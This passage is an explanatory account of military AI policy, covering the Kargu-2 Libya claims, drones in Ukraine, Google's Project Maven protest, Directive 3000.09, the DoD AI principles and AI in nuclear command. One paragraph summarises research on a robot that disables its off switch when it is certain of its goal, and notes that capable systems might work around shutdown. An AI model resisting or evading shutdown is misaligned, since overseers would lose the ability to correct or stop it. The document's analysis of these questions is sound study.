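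The word "or" leaves open which machines attacked whom. The sentence about programming describes what the drones could do if they lost contact, but does not establish that they did. The panel also did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the same battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so casualties are hard to attribute to any one weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone swarms, thought the report "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. But he said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether an operator had used that mode against people.

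The Turkish side denied the claim. Military sources told Al-Monitor, in *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), that the drones had flown to the area by themselves and that operators had then decided on each strike. Turkey's head of defence procurement, İsmail Demir, also rejected the claim, but TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the capability was technically possible. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator had to press a button. But a few weeks before the UN report appeared, Russell noted in Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that STM was advertising the Kargu's autonomous attacks and its ability to recognise faces.

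The company had reason to exaggerate the drone's capabilities when selling it and to play them down after the report. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that it is impossible to say what happened. It suggests that the drones could probably pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell a person from a car, but do little else that people associate with autonomy. Witnesses could not have settled the question, because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not someone is flying it.

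Russell's later essay went further than the evidence. He wrote that Kargus had "autonomously" hunted down the troops, a word the UN panel did not use. He also said that attacking soldiers in full retreat was illegal, but the law generally permits it unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

### Ukraine up to late 2026

The war in Ukraine has tested both sides' predictions much more thoroughly. The film was right that small armed drones would be cheap and common. Ukraine alone made well over a million in 2024, and by early 2025 drones were causing about 70 per cent of casualties in the war, according to a report cited in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025). In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia by truck and attacked bombers on their airfields. Schneier on Security's *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (2025) gives estimates of $35,000 for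 the drones and $7 billion for the aircraft at risk, though the first excludes the trucks and a year and a half of planning.

Governments have mass-produced small lethal drones but have used them mainly as ordinary weapons against soldiers and vehicles. Scharre's doubts about their use as weapons of mass destruction have held up so far.

The number of drones in use has grown faster than their autonomy. Most commonly, a pilot chooses a target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Some systems are more autonomous, such as the swarm that attacked near Bakhmut. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. If that is accurate, Russia had such a weapon about eight years after its ambassador said it would take at least 25 years.

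Russell expected human pilots to become impractical once an attacker wanted tens of thousands of drones. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that tens of thousands are on the front lines in Ukraine, mostly under remote control and not cooperating with each other. Both armies have trained many pilots to fly them. Russell's point still applies to attacks where all the drones fly at once, because one pilot can fly many drones in a week but usually only one at a time. Scharre expects true swarm warfare to develop over several decades.

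Engineers have also found a way to avoid jamming while keeping a human pilot. Some drones trail a long optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian prototype that spins razor wire along the ground to cut the fibres, and adds that every countermeasure can be beaten too. Troops now hang netting over roads and vehicles, so Scharre's chicken wire looks less flippant than it did in 2017, though casualty figures show that many drones still get through.

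No one is publicly known to have carried out a mass killing with an autonomous swarm. Non-state groups have used more drones, as Scharre predicted, but with far less coordination than in the film. Neither army in Ukraine has fielded large numbers of palm-sized drones that hunt people by their faces, despite years of war, probably in large part because such drones don't suit their needs. A drone that small cannot fly far, struggles in wind and carries too little explosive to damage a vehicle. Those limits would matter less to an attacker who wanted to terrorise a city, so the armies' choices are weak evidence of what such a person might build.

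Human operators have already used small drones to hunt civilians. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that Russian drone operators had killed nearly 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The operators could see through the drones' cameras whom they were attacking.

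## Google's Project Maven protest and the Pentagon's own AI rules

By 2017, American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than the military's analysts could watch. That April, Robert Work, who was still deputy defense secretary, created Project Maven to analyze some of the footage with software. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force ran the project.

People first marked vehicles, buildings and other objects in a large set of drone images. A neural network learned from these examples to mark the same kinds of object in new footage. The first version covered 38 kinds. When it found an object, it drew a box on the screen, and an analyst decided what the object was and whether it mattered. The software did not aim or fire weapons. The Defense Department said the aim was to turn its data into "actionable intelligence and insights", according to Global News.

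Google supplied some of the object-recognition software. Neither the company nor the Pentagon advertised this, and leaked emails later showed a senior Google scientist urging colleagues not to mention AI in the publicity. The news site Gizmodo reported the contract in March 2018.

### The employees' letter

About 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. They included dozens of senior engineers, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. In the letter, which IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reprints, the employees asked Pichai to cancel Project Maven and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

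Diane Greene, who led Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. The Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* quotes them as writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

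David Parnas argued in 1985 that missile-defence software could not be trusted to work. The Google employees did not want to work on Maven even though they thought it might work well and make drone strikes more accurate, so better test results could not have answered their objection.

The Pentagon also wanted their work, which was true of few earlier critics. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen employees resigned. Academics sent an open letter of support, which Lucy Suchman and Peter Asaro, both veterans of earlier campaigns, helped write. In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed it to sell the armed forces other things, such as cybersecurity.

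The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, notably the data company Palantir. The employees' prediction about its use came true. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the software had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Its successor helped to select targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Greene's assurance may have been accurate for the work Google did, but it did not cover what the Pentagon would build next.

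Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by early 2026 it had a contract to supply AI models to the military (O'Brien 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). The protest therefore kept one company out of this kind of work for several years but did not stop the work itself.

### Work, Dunford and Shanahan

Robert Work, who had left office by then, answered the employees in June 2018. He accepted that Maven's analysis might eventually contribute to someone's death, but he asked them to consider the American troops, allies and civilians it might save. He also accused Google of creating a moral hazard for itself by opening an AI research centre in Beijing, since he expected the Chinese military to benefit from whatever the centre produced.

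General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more forceful about China. That winter he called it "inexplicable" that American companies would make compromises to do business there but refuse to work with their own armed forces. In March 2019 he told senators that Google's activities in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google denied working with that military and pointed out that it still did other work for the Pentagon.

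The charge of inconsistency had some force against Google's management but was much weaker against its staff, because about 1,400 employees had also signed a protest in August 2018 against a censored search engine Google was developing for China. A company's conduct in China also doesn't show whether it should help with drone strikes. Work's argument about lives was more relevant, but neither he nor the employees had figures to support or refute it.

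Shanahan said little in public during the protest. He did not support it, and in 2026 he recalled having had less sympathy for Google's position in 2018 than he now had for Anthropic's. But at a conference in November 2019 he admitted that the Pentagon had lost control of the story, because hardly anyone had explained the project and employees and reporters had filled the gap with their own guesses. He compared the episode to a canary in a coal mine, and was glad it had happened then rather than on the verge of a war in which the military needed the companies' help.

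His explanation accounts for some of the anger. Engineers who believed that Maven steered armed drones might have calmed down on learning that it drew boxes on video. But more openness would not have satisfied those who objected to helping with strikes at all, and the letter shows that its signatories already knew of Greene's assurance.

Google employees who might have been persuaded needed to know what the Pentagon would refuse to do with their software, but Work and Dunford did not tell them. The department had rules for autonomous weapons, but they did not apply to Maven because software that sorts video is not a weapon.

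### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, known as Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had formed a month earlier but had not yet launched publicly, and the AI researchers' open letter came nearly three years later. Paul Scharre and his colleagues had been drafting the policy while the Defense Science Board was urging the services to use more autonomy, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The Pentagon therefore already shared some of the concerns that technologists later raised.

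The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. American diplomats have since explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not control the weapon by hand. For example, the crew of a Phalanx gun can exercise judgment when they decide to switch it on. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate, which leaves the Pentagon to decide whether it has complied.

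The technical requirements call for engineers to test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". A weapon must finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. Operators need controls they can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off.

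A new autonomous weapon must pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The reviewers are two Defense Department under secretaries and one of the country's two highest-ranking military officers. They check the testing, the operator training, the risk of failure and the legal advice.

Many weapons are exempt from this review. The main exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a weapon set to attack any tank of a given model counts as autonomous. Supervised defensive guns like the Phalanx are also exempt, as long as they target objects and not people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

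The Pentagon reissued the policy in January 2023, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The table shows the main changes.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same |
| What testing should achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions the commander sets |
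| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting bases and platforms with people in them | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| After fielding | Retesting when engineers change the system | Also monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use |
| Urgent waiver | Can cover everything except the legal review | No stated exception |

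The new wording on tests is weaker but more honest. Parnas had argued that testing could never ensure that complicated software would work in a war nobody had seen. The 2023 text partly reflects this, and also requires proof that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour once they discover it. Quick correction is useful for a drone that flies every week, but it would not have helped a missile shield that had to work the first time.

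Another addition shows how differently soldiers and safety researchers can think about risk. The 2023 directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A commander needs a weapon that fires, so a rule that always favoured holding fire would be useless to him. But the directive gives no number for what is acceptable.

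Two deletions probably matter less than they appear to. The old text let the deputy secretary waive the senior review in an emergency, but not the legal review. The new waiver clause lacks that exception, but other paragraphs still require a legal review of every such weapon. The second deleted rule barred an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon from starting to choose its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. Under the new text, a drone designed to do this counts as autonomous, so a designer can add the feature only with senior approval.

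The directive focuses more on enemies and malfunctions than on machines that resist correction. The 2012 version mentions "loss of control", but mostly to mean unauthorised people taking over a weapon. The 2023 version replaces the phrase with a reference to interference by unauthorised people.

### What the review has done

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these changes turned a vague review into one that a weapons programme could complete. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s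 Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also credits the updated directive with clarity and transparent governance.

Outsiders have had little chance to see how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch found that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the revision, officials repeatedly refused to say which systems they had reviewed or would review. The public record is consistent with a strict process that discouraged the services from proposing dangerous weapons, but also with exemptions that covered everything they wanted to build.

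### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

The Google protest made broader rules more urgent, because the Pentagon wanted engineers at commercial companies to work on AI unrelated to autonomous weapons. In 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles.

During the 15-month study, board members and staff consulted more than a hundred people, including computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, business leaders and officers, and held public sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The board said it also sought out AI sceptics, critics of the department and leading engineers who had never worked with the military. The critics could influence how the principles described safety and responsibility, but had less influence over the question of how the department should use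 AI, which was already set. The board did not take up the campaigners' demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The board approved its proposal in October 2019, and the defense secretary adopted a slightly edited version in February 2020. The principles cover all the department's uses of AI, including software like Maven:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for what the AI does.
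- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the people concerned understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** engineers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate those that misbehave.

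Some of the Pentagon's principles closely match the concerns of AI researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic) and five colleagues, described machines that cause damage their designers never thought to forbid, and machines that fail when conditions differ from those in training. The principles on reliability and unintended consequences address both problems. Limiting a system to well-defined uses is also a sensible response to the second problem, although an enemy will try to push the system outside those uses.

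Researchers had also studied the off switch that the Pentagon required, and had found a difficulty that its principle leaves out. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Stuart Russell and three colleagues, analyses a robot that can either let a person switch it off or disable the switch. If the robot is certain that it knows the right goal, it has no reason to let itself be switched off, because that can only prevent it from achieving the goal. If it is uncertain what the person wants, it can do better by leaving the switch alone, since the person's decision to switch it off is useful information. A physical switch is enough for a drone that cannot reason about its operator. For a much more capable system, engineers would also have to make sure that it did not work around the switch, and nobody had a reliable way to do that in 2020.

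The board's text also changed slightly before adoption. The board had proposed that the department "avoid" unintended bias, but the final text only promises to minimise it. The board had also cited behaviour that might escalate a conflict as a reason to deactivate a system, whereas the final text refers to unintended behaviour in general. The broader wording still covers escalation but no longer mentions it as something to look for.

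### The Political Declaration

The State Department offered a similar set of rules to other countries in February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued its directive. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy commits governments to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train personnel not to trust the systems too readily, test the systems throughout their lives, and keep the ability to deactivate them. Much of the wording comes almost directly from the five principles.

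The declaration is not legally binding, and it has no inspectors or penalties. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. American diplomats revised the text in November 2023 and removed the first version's sentence about human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The declaration offered governments that had no policy on military AI an easy way to get one, and it gave officers from different countries a common list of things to check before operating together. It did little about the rivals whose behaviour Work and Dunford had cited as a reason for Americans to help the Pentagon.

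### Accepting the warnings, refusing the ban

One interpretation of these rules is that officials took the technical warnings seriously and rejected only the remedy. The rules' overlap with AI research supports this interpretation, as does the date of the 2012 directive. The treaty campaign was only a month old when the directive was issued, so officials could hardly have written the whole policy to defeat it, although Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban the same week as the directive. Officers also have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, since Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

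A less flattering interpretation is that the department used voluntary rules to avoid binding ones. This fits the Political Declaration better than it fits the directive. By 2023 many states wanted a treaty, and the United States could offer the declaration as an alternative. If the aim was to distract those states, the declaration did not work well, because Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed it and still proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026.

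All but one of the passages that American and Russian diplomats removed from the draft at the UN talks of September 2026 have counterparts in the Pentagon's own directive. For instance, the directive requires that weapons "function as anticipated" and that the people concerned can explain and audit the technology. The exception is the rule that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, since the directive lets an approved autonomous weapon choose its own targets.

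It is not public which government asked for which deletion, so Russia may have wanted some of them more than the United States did. But the American delegation accepted the result. A purely technical objection is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own rules, which had required its engineers to meet similar standards since 2023. A better explanation is that Washington accepts the standards but does not want other governments or courts to judge whether it has met them. American officials would add that they can revise a directive quickly when the technology changes, whereas amending a treaty can take decades, and that Russia might sign a treaty and ignore it.

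The rules also leave out the warnings that would restrict the Pentagon's plans most. None of the documents limits how many autonomous weapons the United States may build or addresses the arms race that AI researchers predicted in 2015. The directive addresses the spread of these weapons only by sending foreign sales through the existing approval process. Officials adopted the advice on making weapons more dependable for their users but left aside most of the advice about what would happen if the weapons became widespread.

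If officials can revise a rule quickly, they can also abandon it quickly. In the United States, for example, Barack Obama restricted the use of landmines in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022. Countries that have joined the landmine treaty can also withdraw, as five European states have decided to do, but they must announce it and wait at least six months.

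### The rules in late 2026

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Unless it has issued one privately, the 2023 directive and the five principles reprinted in it are still in force. The Political Declaration is still not legally binding on the United States.

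The new order kept the technical concerns. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), national security agencies must make sure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability. The wish to move fast works against these requirements. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads this as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two thirds. That office oversees many of the tests the directive requires, so the requirements could remain in force with fewer people to check that they are met.

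Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' drone programmes by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's leaders have told the rest of the department that Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

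Officials do not always describe the existing rules accurately. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. A senator or an engineer who relied on the official's statement would believe that the Pentagon had ruled out weapons that its policy allows it to approve.

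Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a former Marine, wrote to Hegseth that month to ask how the new version would guard against the risks. He also asked about software that recommends targets to people, according to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026). Maven became software of this kind, which the directive still does not cover unless it is part of a weapon.

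Congress has begun to turn parts of the policy into law. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a text in AGORA, requires the defense secretary to report waivers. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would go much further. It would make the senior review a legal requirement, oblige the military to record how its systems select targets, create a register of failures and near misses, and require a way for people to intervene and stop a system. But it also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version mostly asks the Pentagon to update its own policy. Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

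Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate bill does this with the directive's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". It adds some requirements for supervision but does not specify how much judgement a person must exercise before an attack.

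## AI in nuclear command: a warning that defence officials shared

Successive American governments opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons but promised several times that a person would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had warned in the early 1980s that a computer failure could start a nuclear war, and many officers already feared this.

National leaders use nuclear command and control to learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to the crews who hold the weapons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems that serve this purpose. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into these systems or into its formal procedures for a nuclear decision, but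 he was sure that AI would enter the systems around them.

### Where AI could enter

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, expects AI to be used first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Software could sort satellite and radar signals faster than an operator. But nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the software on tests and simulations, and it might misread an event they didn't include. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. The time the software saves is useful only if leaders spend it thinking, and planners may instead use it to plan an earlier response.

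Intelligence analysts use troop movements, intercepted messages and submarine departures to judge whether an enemy is preparing to attack. AI can combine more of this material than any staff could read. But an enemy can plant false material, and Shanahan worries about faked recordings of political leaders and disinformation designed to manipulate warning indicators. Even with genuine data, software might turn many weak signs into one confident prediction of an attack, and a leader who believed it would have a reason to strike first.

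The third use is advice on how to respond. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, discussed it at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he says some advocates want automation to help commanders, including the president, select their options. He fears the extra speed will weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions. If a program leaves an option off the list, the president may never consider it.

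Air Force and Space Force officials want some of these tools. In *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, they told The War Zone that AI could speed up decisions, process intelligence and help with maintenance, but that people would always be "in or at least on the loop". With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval, and with a person on the loop, it acts unless that person stops it. The officials also said that a machine alone would never decide to use a nuclear weapon.

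### The odds that an alarm is false

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The system never misses an attack, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days it would report one real attack and about 100 false ones, so the odds are 100 to 1 that any given alarm is false.

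These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how much an alarm's reliability depends on how rare attacks are. If AI eliminated nine tenths of the false alarms, the odds would still be 10 to 1 that an alarm was false. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might rise to one in a thousand per day, and about ten in eleven of the original system's alarms would then be real. But armed forces also behave unusually in a crisis, which could produce more false alarms just when officers are most ready to believe them.

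Adding a second sensor helps much more than improving the first. If a radar has the same false-alarm rate as the satellites and fails independently of them, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would be real about 99 times in 100. AI could weaken this protection if one model interprets the data from both sensors, or if two models have learned from the same simulations, because a single mistake can then look like independent confirmation.

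### Petrov and Perimeter

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the data. Relations between the two countries were very bad because the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people.

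Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

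American officers had their own false alarms. In November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack after someone loaded a training exercise into them. In June 1980, a faulty chip produced more false warnings of missiles. In both cases, staff checked the sensors directly and found no sign of an attack.

A human check does not always work this well. Petrov said decades later that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. Another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on.

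The Soviet Union also built the closest known thing to an automatic nuclear launch system. Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. According to Breaking Defense, it would detect the seismic shocks of nuclear explosions, try to contact the country's leaders and, if nobody answered, automatically send a launch order to the missiles. Soviet officers who had worked on Perimeter, however, said the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so a small crew in a deep bunker had to approve the order. Some reports suggest that Russia is operating the system again.

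Perimeter had a defensible purpose. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less need to fire on an uncertain warning. Some automation could therefore give people more time to decide. However, a mistake by such a system would come when no leader could be reached to correct it.

### Work and the commanders

In the same 2019 speech in which he attacked the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Robert Work asked his audience to imagine a predictive AI in a nuclear command system that "would launch on certain parameters". He called this "a much, much, much more alarming prospect" than any individual weapon. He also thought an AI could be dangerous without being connected to the missiles. His example was software in a Chinese command centre that predicts an imminent American attack and recommends to officers that they strike first.

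Work had dismissed the danger of autonomous weapons partly because the weapons did not exist. An AI that could launch nuclear missiles did not exist either, so he was applying a looser standard of evidence to the danger that worried him more. That is reasonable when a single failure could kill millions, and those who warn of human extinction make the same argument.

The commanders of US Strategic Command, which would carry out a president's nuclear orders, have accepted AI as an aid but ruled out letting it make decisions. General Anthony Cotton told reporters in August 2024 that American forces prohibited AI from authorising nuclear operations, though China and Russia might not, according to The Washington Times (2024). That autumn he said that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *AI 'Will Enhance'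 Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In November he told an audience that his headquarters did not have, and never would have, a WOPR, the computer that controls American missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

Use of the technology has grown since then. Cotton's successor, quoted by Kimball, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data.

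### What governments have promised

The promises differ in which actions a person must control.

| Date | Who | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Each government's written summary |
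| December 2024 | US Congress | The execution of a president's nuclear decision | Statement of policy in a defence act |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | "Major military actions" | An American official's spoken account |

The three Western governments made the broadest promise of any nuclear states, since "informing" a decision covers early warning and intelligence. They did not mention AI in their paper. In its October 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon repeated the commitment and said that a human would stay "in the loop".

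In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to forbid spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The defence act of December 2024 says instead that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. This statement of policy is weaker than the bill because it does not cut off funding for a system that violates it.

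Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers it in one sentence, and Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and called human control a "straightforward proposition" as a starting point. A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a similar statement in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain the change, and he had no assurance that Trump would honour the understanding.

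A year later the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice, in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

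Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had already voted in committee against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. The explanation he quotes concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general, which American diplomats feared would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit in Washington, both governments announced in writing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are nearly identical, though the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,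 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed to launch no major military operation "without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

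Bessent's version presumably covers nuclear strikes, and it also covers conventional war, which the 2024 sentence did not. But a human could be "involved" by pressing a button when a computer prompts them. The 2024 sentence is a firmer commitment because both governments wrote it down, whereas Bessent described the newer agreement in an interview.

### Why this warning was easier to accept

Officers had seen their own warning systems fail, so they did not need a computer scientist to persuade them that such systems could. But experience of accidents does not explain why officials were willing to rule out machine decisions on nuclear use altogether. The Patriot air-defence system's errors had also given officers first-hand experience of dangerous automation, yet the Pentagon kept automated air defence.

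The practical effects of requiring human approval probably explain more. If a person had to approve each shot from a Phalanx gun, the ship could be sunk, whereas requiring a president to approve a nuclear launch adds a few minutes. The United States can accept that delay because its submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate later. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep the decision, since few presidents or dictators want a machine that can start a war without their approval.

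Cotton's remarks support this explanation. He suspected that China and Russia might let AI authorise nuclear operations but, unlike Work on autonomous weapons, he did not suggest that the United States might have to follow them. Officials seem to worry less about a rival cheating when they lose little by restraining themselves.

The UN vote shows how narrow the agreement was. No nuclear power voted in favour once other states demanded both oversight of the whole command system and published policies to prove it. These wider demands may not have been the only reason, because the Trump administration was also resisting UN involvement in military AI generally.

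Shanahan warns that AI might learn to find submerged submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries rely on to survive a first strike. A government that expected to lose its weapons within minutes would have a stronger motive to automate its response, as Soviet leaders did when they feared losing their command posts.

### Advice from a machine

A promise about the launch decision does not cover the information the decision-maker receives. Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks, but also well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". He is more concerned about systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports about an enemy's submarines, and a second analyst might include the summary in a wider assessment. Nuclear planners might then rely on that assessment without knowing that part of it came from a chatbot.

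People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when tired or short of time, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Errors can spread through connected systems, and AI agents that act on their own would make those errors harder to trace. Shanahan's background makes the objection more credible, since Maven was one of the supposedly unrelated systems he now wants officials to examine.

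Some researchers inside the armed forces share the concern. In Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, Bergin warns that an attack on a command or warning system serving both conventional and nuclear forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, even in a conventional war. Bergin recommends separate command systems for conventional forces, which would cost far more than a promise about launch orders.

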